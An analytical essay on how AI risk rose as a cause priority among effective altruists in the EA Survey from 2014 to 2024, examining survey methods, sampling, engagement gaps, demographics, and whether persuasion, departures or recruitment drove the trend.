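# AI risk as a priority in the Effective Altruism Survey, 2014 to 2024

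## What does the EA Survey measure, and whom does it reach?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways to do the most good with given resources. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. People in the movement, called "EAs", divide the world's problems into cause areas and argue about which deserve more money and more careers. Global health and poverty includes malaria nets, vitamin A and cash for poor families. Animal welfare covers farmed animals and, for some EAs, wild ones too. Biosecurity (preventing pandemics) and nuclear security are among the causes that address existential risks, which are threats to humanity's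 survival or long-term prospects. "Meta" causes include building the movement and researching which causes should come first.

AI risk is the survey's category for reducing risks from artificial intelligence. The worry is that advanced systems may stop following human instructions and values, with human extinction as the worst case. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) describes AI safety as a small technical field that grew large and well funded, and that many people now join because of AI rather than EA. This makes it harder to judge how the field is doing from a survey of EAs.

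A volunteer team from .impact and Charity Science put the first EA Survey online in May 2014, and .impact ran the next in November 2015. Renamed Rethink Charity, .impact also ran the 2017 survey, still led by volunteers, and the 2018 and 2019 surveys, for which researchers at Rethink Priorities wrote the analysis. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has run the survey since 2020, though Nolan and Forlini credit the 2024 survey to the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site where the results appear. There was no survey in 2016 or 2021. A shorter supplement followed the 2022 survey in December 2023 and January 2024, and the latest full survey was in 2024.

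### The priority question

Respondents go down a list of causes and indicate roughly how much EAs should prioritise each one. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, give the five options, which run as follows in paraphrase:

1. The cause should get no resources.
2. It should get some resources, though it isn't a priority.
3. It deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities.
4. It should be a near-top priority.
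5. It should be the top priority.

The question is about what the community should do and doesn't measure where respondents work or donate. Rating one cause highly doesn't require rating another lower, so a respondent can give every cause a four.

The reports summarise the answers in two main ways, and the two can disagree. The mean rating averages all the marks. The top-priority share counts only the fives. Suppose ten people rate two causes:

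| | Marks from ten people | Top-priority share | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | four 5s, six 2s | 40% | 3.2 |
| Cause B | one 5, eight 4s, one 3 | 10% | 4.0 |

A cause can have more respondents calling it a top priority than another cause does, yet have a lower mean rating. *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) found that 21% of respondents made animal welfare a top priority, against 15% for biosecurity. Biosecurity still had the higher mean, because 47% put it near the top while about 45% gave animal welfare a three or less.

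The mean also has a weakness. It treats the step from "some" to "significant" resources as equal to the step from "near-top" to "top", but respondents may not see them as equal. Jamie E and Moss therefore also compared causes in pairs. A respondent who rates cause A above cause B contributes 1, a tie contributes 0.5, and the reverse contributes 0. An average near 0.5 means that respondents rated neither cause above the other overall. This method doesn't assume equal steps because it uses only the order of each respondent's ratings.

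The survey's published percentages do not all have the same denominator. In 2018 and 2019, the top option carried a note telling people to choose only one cause, but about 16% chose several. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* reports 403 such people, and Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports 278 of the 1,687 who picked any top priority. The published 2019 shares are percentages of all top-priority responses, while the 2024 shares are percentages of respondents. If ten people give twelve top-priority responses and four go to one cause, that cause has 40% of the respondents but 33% of the responses. Comparing a 2019 share with a 2024 one without adjusting for this would therefore overstate a rise.

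### Comparing one wave with another

The cause list has also changed under the respondents' hands.

| Wave | People in the results | Changes to the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | at least 863 | Yes-or-no answers on each cause |
| 2015 | 2,352 | Five-point scale begins |
| 2017 | at least 1,160 | Scale kept |
| 2018 | 2,601 | Biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks become separate causes |
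| 2019 | 2,513 | New questions on engagement and on a single preferred broad cause |
| 2020 | 2,166 | Movement building and "broad longtermism" join the list; rationality and decision-making leaves it |
| 2022 | 3,567 | New questions on ideas behind the causes |
| 2023–24 supplement | about 600 | Respondents divide resources among causes by percentage |
| 2024 | 2,078 | Respondents divide resources among four broad headings |

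The minimum figures for 2014 and 2017 are the numbers of people who answered the gender question. In 2024, between 1,795 and 1,877 people rated each cause.

Trends in ratings can only start in 2015 because the 2014 survey used a yes-or-no format. The wording of some options differed slightly in 2015 and 2017, though Jamie E and Moss judge that the meaning was the same. The 2018 change did the most to make top-priority shares hard to compare across years. Earlier lists had AI and one other entry for the far future, while the 2018 list had AI and three other existential risks, which *EA Survey 2018* acknowledges amounted to "splitting the vote". One remedy is to merge the four risks and count each person once. But it is debatable which causes belong in the merged group, since someone might favour better decision-making, or work on climate change, for the sake of the distant future.

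In 2019 the survey also made respondents pick one broad cause. Global poverty had been the most common top priority on the detailed list, but the long-term future and existential risk came first on the forced choice, with 41%. Almost the same people answered both questions in the same sitting, which is a good reason to be cautious about any headline on the community's "top cause".

The mean rating of AI risk since 2015 is about as comparable from year to year as any series in the survey. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, AI risk is one of only six categories that stayed constant through every survey up to then, along with global poverty, animal welfare, climate change, cause prioritisation and meta. Adding causes to the list also distorts mean ratings less than top-priority shares, because respondents can rate a new cause highly without lowering their ratings of others.

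### "Longtermist" and "neartermist"

Many of the reports sort causes into longtermist and neartermist. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-term future matter most, but the labels come largely from a statistical pattern. In 2020 the team ran an exploratory factor analysis, which finds sets of answers that tend to rise and fall together. It produced three sets: existential risks with broad longtermism, the meta causes, and a set including global poverty that the team called neartermist. For the 2022 data, Jamie E and Moss counted AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear risk and other existential or longtermist causes as longtermist, and global poverty, mental health and other near-term causes as neartermist. They put animal welfare, climate change and the meta causes under "other". In some analyses they also subtracted each person's average rating of neartermist causes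 from their average rating of longtermist ones.

JWS, a commenter on that report, objected that longtermism is a justification for working on a cause, not a property of the cause. Someone who cares only about people alive today can rank nuclear war high because of the record of near misses, and many people in AI safety expect the danger to arrive within years. There is also an excellent longtermist case for economic growth in poor countries, because growth compounds. JWS feared that the labels would reinforce divisions that the data don't establish, and thought the caveats should not be in footnotes.

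David Moss, a co-author of most of the reports, agreed that people may support these causes for other reasons, but defended the grouping, arguing that the causes do have something in common, the terms are widely used, and no alternative is clearly better. Moss also reported that agreement with an explicit statement of longtermism correlated at 0.457 with the longtermist-minus-neartermist score. That correlation is fairly strong for a single survey item, but it leaves about four-fifths of the variation in the score unexplained, so JWS's warning against reading motives into the labels still holds. Moss guessed that the split has more to do with what kinds of evidence and odds people accept than with how they feel about the future.

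Pedersen and Moss dropped the composite scores in 2024 and instead had respondents divide resources among longtermist, near-term human, near-term animal and other causes. A reader asked whether AI risk still counted as longtermist. Moss answered that the report no longer classified it, but that people who rated it highly allocated almost twice as much to the longtermist category. However, that category's full name was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so a person worried about AI in the next decade would have little reason to choose another category.

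### Engagement

Since 2019, respondents have also rated their own engagement with EA on a five-level scale. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* gives examples of each level. "No engagement" means having only heard of EA. "Mild" means a few articles or podcasts, or about five hours on the website of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. "Moderate" might mean regularly attending a local group and sometimes considering EA principles in decisions about work or giving. Examples of "considerable" engagement include attending an EA Global conference or applying for career coaching, and examples of "high" engagement include leading a group or working at an EA-aligned organisation. The reports usually combine the lowest three levels into "low engagement" and the upper two into "high engagement". In 2022, roughly 45% of respondents were in the low group and 55% in the high group.

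Before 2019 the analysts had no engagement scale and used substitutes such as EA Forum membership, which about 20% of the 2018 sample had. The newer scale matches behaviour reasonably well. 74% of respondents at the top level had attended an EA Global conference, compared with almost none at the mild or moderate levels. The match is partly circular, because the scale's description of "considerable" engagement mentions the conference. Treating attendance as a sign of engagement also favours people who live near London or San Francisco, where the conferences are more frequent.

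A commenter called Grayden raised a deeper objection. The examples favour work inside EA organisations, so someone who earns a salary elsewhere and gives much of it to global health may look less engaged while being just as committed. Moss agreed that engagement isn't commitment, but pointed out that other measures, including having taken the Giving What We Can pledge, show the same lean towards longtermist causes. That is a strong reply, because the pledge is closely tied to charity for the poor. So the wording is probably not the only reason highly engaged respondents rate AI risk higher, though it may well exaggerate the gap.

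### Who answers

The published results cover people who identify with EA, so they exclude AI safety researchers who reject the label. In 2017 the test was whether a person could "however loosely" be described as an effective altruist. By 2019 the survey had two screening questions and a sincerity check, and the analysts left out about 360 people who answered no to at least one of the screening questions.

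The survey is a convenience sample of people who identify as effective altruists, made up of those who see a link and decide to click it. A pollster studying Americans can draw names at random from a population whose size and make-up are known, but nobody has a list of effective altruists, so the organisers look for them where they expect to find them. McGeoch and Hurford report contacting more than 300 individuals and groups to distribute the 2017 survey, and use a hypothetical example to show how this approach can produce an unrepresentative sample. In their example, a website has 500 EAs, all men, of whom 400 respond, and a Facebook group has 1,000, all women, of whom 100 respond. The sample is 80% male, although only a third of the population is.

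An early comment under Wildeford (2015), *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, argued that the results depended on which groups had promoted the survey. The commenter, Greg, compared it to surveying Oxford's Christians through their churches. If the Catholic priest announces the survey and the evangelical pastor declines to, the researcher will conclude that Oxford's Christians are overwhelmingly Catholic. In 2014 the online forum LessWrong had put the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can had not emailed its members. LessWrong has a long-standing interest in AI, so the sampling likely biased the results on causes. Greg would not have been surprised to learn that the survey had oversampled LessWrong by 5%, or threefold, and a bigger sample would not correct this. Moss replied that the team would have used a sampling frame known to be representative if one had existed.

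The organisers have tried to gauge the problem by comparing respondents who arrived through different channels. For the 2015 survey, .impact first released it only to the main EA Facebook group, as a benchmark, and found no statistically significant difference between channels in respondents' primary cause. Two years later, McGeoch and Hurford found differences in support for causes, so the mix of channels can affect the results.

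In 2024 the team took much the same position as Moss had nine years before, that nobody can say how representative the sample is because nobody knows the true composition of the EA community. The team suspected that less engaged people are less likely to take part. Since those people rate AI risk lower, the whole-sample average probably overstates how highly it is rated among everyone who loosely identifies with EA. This bias would distort the trend if it changed between waves. It may have changed, since the 2024 sample was about 40% smaller than the 2022 sample, and the people who stopped answering may differ from those who continued.

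## How far has AI risk risen, and among whom?

AI risk rose from a minority interest among effective altruists in 2015 to sharing first place with global health and poverty by 2024. The table lists figures that can be roughly compared between waves. "Top or near-top" includes ratings of 4 as well as 5. Blank cells mark years without a usable figure.

| Wave | Poverty: top | AI risk: top | Poverty: top or near-top | AI risk: top or near-top | Highest mean rating |
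|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 37% | 9.4% at most | | | Poverty |
| 2017 | 41% | 16% | | about 45% | |
| 2018 | | | 65% | 31–48% | |
| 2019 | | | 62% | 44–49% | Poverty |
| 2020 | | | | | Poverty |
| 2022 | | | | | Poverty and AI risk |
| 2024 | 30% | 35% | about 70% | about 70% | AI risk and poverty |

In 2015, .impact reported that cause prioritisation (research into which causes should come first) came second to poverty, with 9.4%, so AI risk can't have had a larger share than that. About 16% of respondents thought AI risk should get no resources. By 2017 that figure had fallen to about 6%, and 237 people made AI the top priority, compared with 601 for poverty. Another 150 chose the far future apart from AI, so the two groups combined would still have been well behind poverty.

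The 2017 percentages are probably not all shares of respondents. About 45% of respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority, but AI's percentages for those two ratings can't add up to more than about 30%, since its top percentage was 16% and even poverty, the most common near-top choice, had only about 14%. The near-top percentages are most likely shares of all near-top answers, and the 41% and 16% may well be shares of answers too. If so, more than 16% of people made AI a top priority in 2017, and the rise to 35% in 2024 is a little less steep than it looks.

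AI risk's standing changed little in the next two waves. In 2018 it had the second-largest number of top-priority answers, but poverty was still well ahead. The *EA Survey 2018 Series* reports a median rating of four for poverty and three for every other cause. In 2019 climate change overtook AI risk on top-priority answers, though AI risk kept the higher mean rating. Rethink Charity thought the gap between them was small and couldn't tell whether it came from the sampling, from new members or from people changing their views.

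The long-term future came first in the 2019 forced choice, but that result doesn't measure support for prioritizing AI risk alone. Of the people who had made AI risk a top priority, 85% chose the long-term future, but so did 46% of those who had made climate change a top priority.

In 2020, poverty still had a significantly higher mean rating than every other cause, with AI risk and cause prioritisation roughly level behind it. When Jamie E and Moss compared the 2022 ratings in pairs, they found that poverty, AI risk and biosecurity were roughly even. In 2024, AI risk and global health had level mean ratings, but slightly more people called AI risk the top priority.

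AI risk seems to have caught up with global poverty mainly by rising, at least since 2018. The share of respondents rating AI risk top or near-top rose from between 44% and 49% in 2019 to about 70% in 2024. The share for poverty was 65% in 2018, 62% in 2019 and about 70% in 2024. Poverty's mean rating did fall between 2015 and 2020, which helped AI risk catch up in the early years. The 2024 poverty figure isn't perfectly comparable with the earlier ones, because the category now has "health" in its name and may attract people who would have hesitated over "global poverty".

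### What happened to the other causes

Besides AI risk, animal welfare is the only cause whose mean rating has risen since 2022. Biosecurity fell slightly, though Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that 62% of respondents still rated it a top or near-top priority in 2024. Climate change and mental health fell to their lowest recorded averages. The rise in AI risk was therefore not part of a general rise across causes, at least between 2022 and 2024.

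The timing of the earlier, more general rise is less clear. In its analysis of the 2024 data, the survey team dates the peak for most causes to 2020 and partly attributes it to the war in Ukraine. But Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, so it can't explain answers from 2020. Jamie E and Moss had earlier found that ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, and they suggested the pandemic and the war as possible reasons. The two accounts are hard to reconcile for nuclear security, and 2022 looks like the more plausible peak. Ratings of AI risk rise in both accounts, so this discrepancy doesn't affect that result.

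The newest ratings are now about two years old. Sleegers and Moss opened the survey on 9 December 2024 and planned to close it at the end of the month (*Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, 2024). The analysis of causes appeared in Moss's list of EA Forum posts almost a year later, on 4 December 2025. A reader commenting on Ballan's summary asked why there hadn't been a 2025 survey.

### The gap between more and less engaged respondents

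Respondents differ more by engagement than by any other characteristic in the survey. In 2022, highly engaged respondents gave AI risk the highest average rating of any cause, and in pairwise comparisons they put both AI risk and biosecurity above global poverty. They rated climate change especially low. Less engaged respondents rated global poverty highest and put climate change reliably above most of the other causes.

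Jamie E and Moss also looked at which causes each person rated highest, because averages don't show how many people lean each way. If someone gave nothing a five but gave AI risk and biosecurity a four, both counted as highest.

| Causes with the person's highest rating, 2022 | Highly engaged | Less engaged | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist only | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| Neartermist only | 13% | 31% | 21% |
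| Both, or neither | 40% | 43% | 42% |

"Neither" includes people whose favourite was animal welfare or climate change. The highly engaged favoured longtermist causes over neartermist ones by more than three to one, while the less engaged leaned slightly towards neartermist causes. About four in ten of both the highly engaged and the less engaged fit neither group, and 26% of the whole sample had a longtermist and a neartermist cause tied at the top.

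In 2024, highly engaged respondents again gave higher ratings to AI risk, movement building and animal welfare, while less engaged respondents gave higher ratings to climate change and global health. High engagement was the strongest predictor in the team's models, which also included age, gender, ethnicity, student status and the year a person got involved.

The models for individual causes explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in ratings in 2019, and at most 17% in 2018. A respondent's high engagement indicates which way they probably lean, but most of the difference between respondents remains unexplained.

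In 2019, LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of non-members of rating AI risk a top priority, with other variables held constant (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). Rethink Charity warned that the model probably overstated such associations because many of its variables overlap. In 2018, EA Forum members also tended to rate AI risk higher, and people who belonged to both sites rated it highest. Climate change ranked third in the whole 2018 sample but near the bottom among Forum members, so their priorities were a misleading guide to those of the wider community.

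In 2022, respondents also tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty lower if they agreed with four statements: an explicit endorsement of longtermism; comfort with low-probability, high-impact projects; willingness to be roughly risk-neutral; and the view that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds. Respondents who agreed with one of these statements tended to agree with the others. Average agreement with the four explained about 30% of the variation in the longtermist-minus-neartermist score. This is far more than the demographic models explained for individual causes, although the comparison is rough because the outcomes differ.

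The same beliefs were much less closely related to ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security. Support for prioritizing AI risk therefore seems to depend on a more distinctive set of ideas than support for preventing pandemics. In 2024, people who rated AI risk highly were also more likely to disagree that EAs should defer to mainstream experts.

### Gender, age and place

The clearest figures on gender come from 2018, when 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women chose AI risk as the top priority. Climate change was the top priority for 7.9% of men and 15.7% of women. Poverty was the most common first choice for both. In 2019, when respondents had to choose one broad cause, men leaned towards the long-term future, while women most often chose global poverty.

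Later surveys make the gender gap look smaller, or at least more complicated. In 2020, more engaged men and non-men rated longtermist causes similarly, but non-men rated neartermist causes higher at every level of engagement. They differed in how much priority they gave to poverty and mental health, not existential risk. In 2022, being a man still predicted a stronger preference for longtermist over neartermist causes after controlling for engagement, age and several other variables. For 2024, Ballan lists gender differences on climate change, mental health and global poverty, but not on AI risk.

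In 2018, younger respondents were more likely to put AI risk first, while older respondents were more likely to choose climate change. Older respondents also gave lower ratings to longtermist causes generally in 2022. White respondents were slightly more favorable to those causes, and being a student made little difference.

The San Francisco Bay Area is home to much of the AI industry and several AI safety organisations. In 2017, 62.7% of respondents there rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. But Bay Area residents made up only 3.7% of respondents and 9.6% of those who made AI risk the top priority. Without them, AI risk's top-priority share that year would have been about 15% instead of 16%. Even in 2024, when 5.7% of respondents lived in the Bay Area, they were too few to account for much of the increase in priority given to AI risk.

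By 2024, respondents in Britain and the rest of Europe rated AI risk highest, above those in the United States. Engagement may explain some of the difference, since 41% of British respondents were at the top of the five-level engagement scale, compared with 24% of Americans. Britain's average longtermist-minus-neartermist score was about 0.18 higher than that of the United States, a small difference given that scores within each country have a standard deviation of about one.

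The team's other 2024 analysis suggests even more caution. An early version of its model showed that living outside the United States affected ratings of AI risk. When the analysts looked country by country, they found that a few unusual countries, such as India and the Philippines, probably explained this effect, and that the United States looked much like most others, so they dropped the variable. AI risk has more support in some places than others, but the difference is not simply between the United States and everywhere else.

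### Dividing up the resources

When respondents to the 2023–24 supplement had to divide EA's resources instead of rating causes, the averages were:

| Cause | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

Global health was clearly ahead of AI risk here, only a year after the two had been level in the ratings. Highly engaged respondents gave more to AI risk and farmed animals than less engaged respondents did, but they too gave the largest share to global health. This is surprising because AI risk was their group's highest-rated cause in 2022. The two surveys had different samples, and respondents may also think that the most important cause isn't necessarily the one that can use the most money.

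The order also depends on how one groups the causes. A commenter, Mata'i Souchon, pointed out that farmed and wild animals together get 23.8%, slightly more than AI risk. Grouping AI with the other existential risks gives 39.2%, well above global health. It may be safer to compare how many people gave each individual cause their largest share, counting ties. Jamie E and Moss estimated that about half did so for global health and 37% for AI risk.

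The 2024 survey used broader categories, and its published averages are 36.6% for near-term human causes, 35.0% for longtermist causes, 24.3% for near-term animal causes and 10.0% for everything else. These add up to 105.9% because the team calculated each average only from the people who had filled in that category. Anyone who left "other" blank to mean zero was therefore excluded from its average instead of lowering it. If most of the blanks were in "other", its true share is nearer 4% and the first three figures are about right. If the blanks were spread evenly, each figure should be reduced by about 6% of its value. Either way, longtermist and near-term human causes are nearly level.

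Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. The overall averages depend on the mix of respondents, about 57% of whom were highly engaged, to judge from these numbers. With an even split, near-term human causes would have led by about three points instead of one and a half. In the supplement, the highly engaged gave more to global health than to AI risk alone, which is consistent with these figures because the longtermist category covers more than AI.

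Jamie E and Moss compared the supplement with Ben Todd's estimate of actual EA spending in 2019, and found that respondents wanted less for global health, and more for AI and farmed animals, than the movement was then spending. They also compared it with the 2019 Leaders' Forum, whose participants had given their own ideal division of spending. The leaders wanted more for AI and existential risk than survey respondents did, and less for global health. Grayden, the commenter who criticised the engagement scale, objected that people who promote global health had historically not been invited to the forum, which, if true, would partly explain the leaders' preferences.

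Both benchmarks were four years old when the supplement ran. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* gives a more recent, rough estimate, produced with help from the AI model Claude. It puts about 50% of the money in global health, 30% in reducing global catastrophic risks (up from about 20% in 2024) and 10% in animal welfare. Two organisations, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, account for about 80% of that money, so the estimate mostly reflects their decisions. Catastrophic risk now gets nearly as large a share as respondents wanted for longtermist causes in 2024. Animal welfare gets less than half the share respondents would give it, so the mismatch is proportionally larger there than for catastrophic risk, which includes AI risk.

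### A survey with a different answer

AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI safety research, surveyed about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week working on an EA cause. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk and other existential risks, although people this involved in EA would be expected to favour AI risk. About 35% disagreed that EA's shift towards longtermist causes had been positive, and about 30% agreed. About a quarter thought those causes should be the community's main focus, while about 45% thought they shouldn't. Participants had expected much more support for longtermist causes among other EAs. AE Studio had also hoped for more support, so it is hard to attribute the result to wishful thinking.

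David Moss replied that the larger EA Survey shows the opposite, even among people who do this work. It had over 500 respondents employed at EA organisations and over 800 doing direct work on a cause, and both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. So AE Studio's focus on active people can't explain the difference. Moss also thought "promising" was a poor substitute for "priority", because it suggests an early stage. A person might call a small, neglected field promising and still think a mature one deserves more resources.

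AE Studio replied that different questions can be expected to produce different results, and that EAs could have rated every cause as very promising. That is a fair explanation for some of the gap, but it also means the question wasn't really measuring priorities. The sample is a bigger problem. AE Studio recruited only 250 people from more than ten cause areas, so the average depends heavily on how many came from each. Moss noticed that almost twice as many respondents gave animal welfare the highest rating as gave it the next highest, whereas ratings in the EA Survey cluster around the middle. One would expect that pattern if animal advocates were overrepresented in the sample, but it doesn't prove that they were.

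The EA Survey is therefore the better guide to how EAs rank causes. AE Studio's questions about the community's shift towards AI risk are harder to dismiss, because a person can rate AI risk highly and still dislike how far the community has shifted. Moss and AE Studio agreed that at least a significant minority of EAs think the shift has gone too far.

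## Did people change their minds, or did the membership change?

A group's average can rise without anyone in the group changing their mind. If five of ten effective altruists rate AI risk highly and two of the other five leave, support rises from 50% to about 63%. If two AI enthusiasts then join, it reaches 70%. Persuasion, selective departure and recruitment can therefore all produce the same trend. Some critics also say that the survey's engagement scale favours people who work on AI.

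David Moss wrote in the comments on the *EA Survey 2018 Series* that several of these processes were probably happening at once and reinforcing one another. People who find the arguments about AI convincing may get more involved in EA, while people who don't may drift away. Some other trait might make people both more involved in EA and more interested in AI. Moss wrote that the team would need data following individuals over time to know how much each process mattered; a little of that data already existed.

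### The same people, two years apart

Respondents can leave an email address, which the team encrypts and uses to recognise them in later surveys. Hurford and Barnett matched 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. For each cause, they counted those who had newly come to rate it a top or near-top priority and subtracted those who had stopped doing so. They also looked at the top rating alone. Converted from percentages into people, their figures are:

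| | Raised it | Lowered it | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, to or from top or near-top | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| AI risk, to or from top | 24 | 13 | +11 |
| Poverty, to or from top or near-top | 9 | 17 | −8 |
| Poverty, to or from top | 11 | 35 | −24 |

The net gain of 29 for AI risk is about 16% of the panel. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split as lopsided as 36 to 7 would occur less than one time in ten thousand. The 17 to 9 split against poverty is much weaker evidence, because one at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. Poverty's clearer loss was in top ratings, but many people who stopped putting it first seem to have kept caring about it. At least 18 of the 35 who demoted it must still have rated it near-top, since only 17 people dropped it below that level.

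This is the survey's best evidence of persuasion, but the 184 are an unusual group. Rethink Priorities reports that only 16% of the self-identified EAs who left an email address in 2015 gave the same one in 2017. Some of the others had surely just changed addresses. Another estimate, which compares the size of earlier samples with the years later respondents say they joined, suggests that about 60% of EAs remain after four or five years.

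The panel contains only people who stayed. Anyone who got tired of hearing about AI and left before 2017 is missing, so the panel probably overstates how far the typical 2015 respondent moved. It also ends before the large rise between 2019 and 2024.

### What people remember

The 2019 survey asked people whether their cause had changed since they first got involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said it had. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 11% had left climate change. The survey didn't ask which cause they had moved to, so Rethink Charity looked at their answers to the forced choice between broad causes, where about 54% had picked the long-term future.

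Among people who picked the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who picked global poverty.

Some of this would happen even if people switched at random. If most people arrive prioritizing global poverty, most switchers will be leaving global poverty. On the detailed list of causes, people who had started with poverty moved to a wide range of others. AI risk was their most common new top priority, but far fewer than half chose it. The long-term future is also a broad category, so someone who went from nuclear security to AI risk would count as a switcher while staying within that category. People may also misremember what they believed several years ago.

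A further problem is that people can change cause without changing their minds. *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (Todd, 2020) found that the most engaged survey respondents had much the same priorities as the movement's leaders, and commenters argued about how this had come about. Denise Melchin wrote that an outsider might have taken Melchin for a convert to longtermism, but Melchin was fairly agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of personal ones. Michelle Hutchinson looked like a late convert, but had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 and for years hadn't known how to act on it.

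A confidential survey should reduce the pressure to feign agreement with the community. It does less to limit the effect of deference, because people who defer to the community can sincerely report its priorities as their own.

### The changing mix of respondents

Highly engaged respondents rate AI risk higher than others do, and their share of the sample grew from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. Holding each group's views fixed and changing only its size would show how much this growth affected the average rating.

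In 2022, 47% of the highly engaged and 26% of the less engaged gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes. With the two groups in their 2019 proportions, the overall share would have been:

(0.44 × 47%) + (0.56 × 26%) = 35.2%

With the 2022 proportions, it is:

(0.55 × 47%) + (0.45 × 26%) = 37.6%

The change in the mix therefore adds only about 2.3 percentage points. Jamie E and Moss introduced this way of counting with the 2022 data, so there is no published 2019 figure for comparison.

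Growth in the highly engaged share can explain only part of the rise in AI risk's priority. That share grew by about 13 points between 2019 and 2024. Even if every highly engaged person rated AI risk top or near-top and no less engaged person did, this growth would have added only about 13 points to the overall share giving it those ratings, which rose by at least 21 points. The actual contribution must be much smaller than 13 points, because the two groups' ratings are nowhere near that far apart.

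When a reader asked whether the changing mix of respondents explained the trend, Moss replied that it would be expected to contribute, but that ratings of AI risk had risen among both more and less engaged respondents between 2019 and 2022. This doesn't prove that people changed their minds, because the people in each group also change from one survey to the next.

Gender and age are even less promising explanations. Men tended to rate AI risk higher in the earlier surveys, but their share of respondents fell from 74% in 2015 to 69% in 2024. Respondents' average age rose from 27 in 2014 to 32 in 2024, and younger respondents favoured AI risk more in 2018. Both changes should have held down AI risk's ratings slightly. A change in the mix of respondents can move an average far only if the groups differ a lot, and the survey's models left most of the variation in people's priorities unexplained.

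### Who leaves

People in the movement disagree about whether departures mattered more than changes of mind. In the discussion under Todd's post, the philosopher Michael Plant suspected that the community had come to agree with its leaders mainly because people who disagreed had left. Jonas Vollmer knew many more people who had come to accept longtermism than people who had left because of it. Moss had heard many people talk about leaving for this reason but didn't know of any who had.

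EA's causes are one reason respondents have given for losing interest in EA or being dissatisfied with it. In 2019, 18% of respondents said their interest in EA had fallen over the past year. Of those who gave a reason, 18% said they were too busy, the most common explanation, and 12% cited a mismatch over causes, the second most common. Some in this second group were frustrated that one cause had come to dominate. In 2020, according to Rethink Priorities, the two most common complaints from people explaining their low satisfaction were a lack of diversity and indifference to EA's causes or disagreement with its priorities.

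The complaint had become more specific by the winter of 2023–24. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) covers 304 written answers about what made people dissatisfied. Cause prioritization was a very important reason for 22%, and 16% specifically blamed too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism (most of them are also in the 22%). In the same survey, 39% said they had become less engaged over the previous year and 29% said more. But this was a year after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's biggest donors, and people had many other reasons to pull back. Leadership and scandals came up about as often as causes.

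In 2024, people who rated AI risk higher were also more satisfied with the community, and the link was stronger for AI risk than for almost any other cause. For global poverty, satisfaction peaked among people who gave the cause a middling priority and was lower among those who rated it highest.

The 2024 answers don't clearly show that the less satisfied people were about to leave. Respondents' ratings of AI risk had little relation to whether they expected to be involved in three years' time. In 2022, preferring longtermist causes had correlated modestly (0.29) with expecting to stay. Some of those who expected to leave then may have done so by 2024.

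The best check would be to see which respondents can't be matched to a later survey. The team could not match roughly three quarters of the 2022 respondents to anyone in the 2024 survey. These people may have left EA, skipped the survey or used another email address. Moss used the matching to test a reader's suspicion that left-wing members had quit EA in large numbers. Left-wing respondents were not much more likely to be missing than others, at 77% compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre. Of the left-wing respondents Moss could still track, 27% had moved to the centre-left. For politics, changes of mind seem to explain more than departures do.

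Moss published that comparison for political views but not for causes. The same comparison by 2022 ratings of AI risk would be more useful than all the indirect evidence above. If people who rated AI risk a one or a two were much more likely to drop out of the survey than people who rated it a five, selective departure would be a serious explanation.

If nobody had joined or changed their mind after 2019, the share of people rating AI risk top or near-top could have risen from 47% that year to 70% in 2024 only if those who gave it that rating were about 2.6 times as likely to stay as everyone else. Spread evenly over the five years, that is a factor of about 1.5 every two years. Between 2022 and 2024, the corresponding differences between the left, centre-left and centre were only a factor of about 1.2. It is possible that selective departures explain the whole rise, but that would be surprising,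 while it is easy to believe that they explain some of it.

### Who joins

In the early years, recruitment probably slowed AI risk's rise as a priority. Hurford and Barnett divided the 2017 respondents into those who had heard of EA by 2013 and those who came later. About half of the earlier group rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, compared with a smaller share of the later group.

The panel data fit a story that was popular in the movement at the time, that people arrive caring about poverty and gradually learn to care about AI. Comparing newcomers with veterans can't establish this, because people who join in different years may differ from the start. For example, Hurford and Barnett found that newcomers were less keen on global poverty than veterans in 2015 but keener by 2017.

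Later, recruitment may have started to shift the membership towards AI risk instead. The *EA Survey 2018 Series* noted that 80,000 Hours was a growing source of new EAs. People who got involved that way tended to rate AI risk higher, while those who came through Giving What We Can or The Life You Can Save, a charity founded to promote giving to the global poor, leaned towards poverty. In 2019 the odds of prioritizing AI were 1.9 times as high for people who had come through 80,000 Hours, other things being equal. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to seek out 80,000 Hours. That would still be recruitment, but 80,000 Hours would not have changed their minds.

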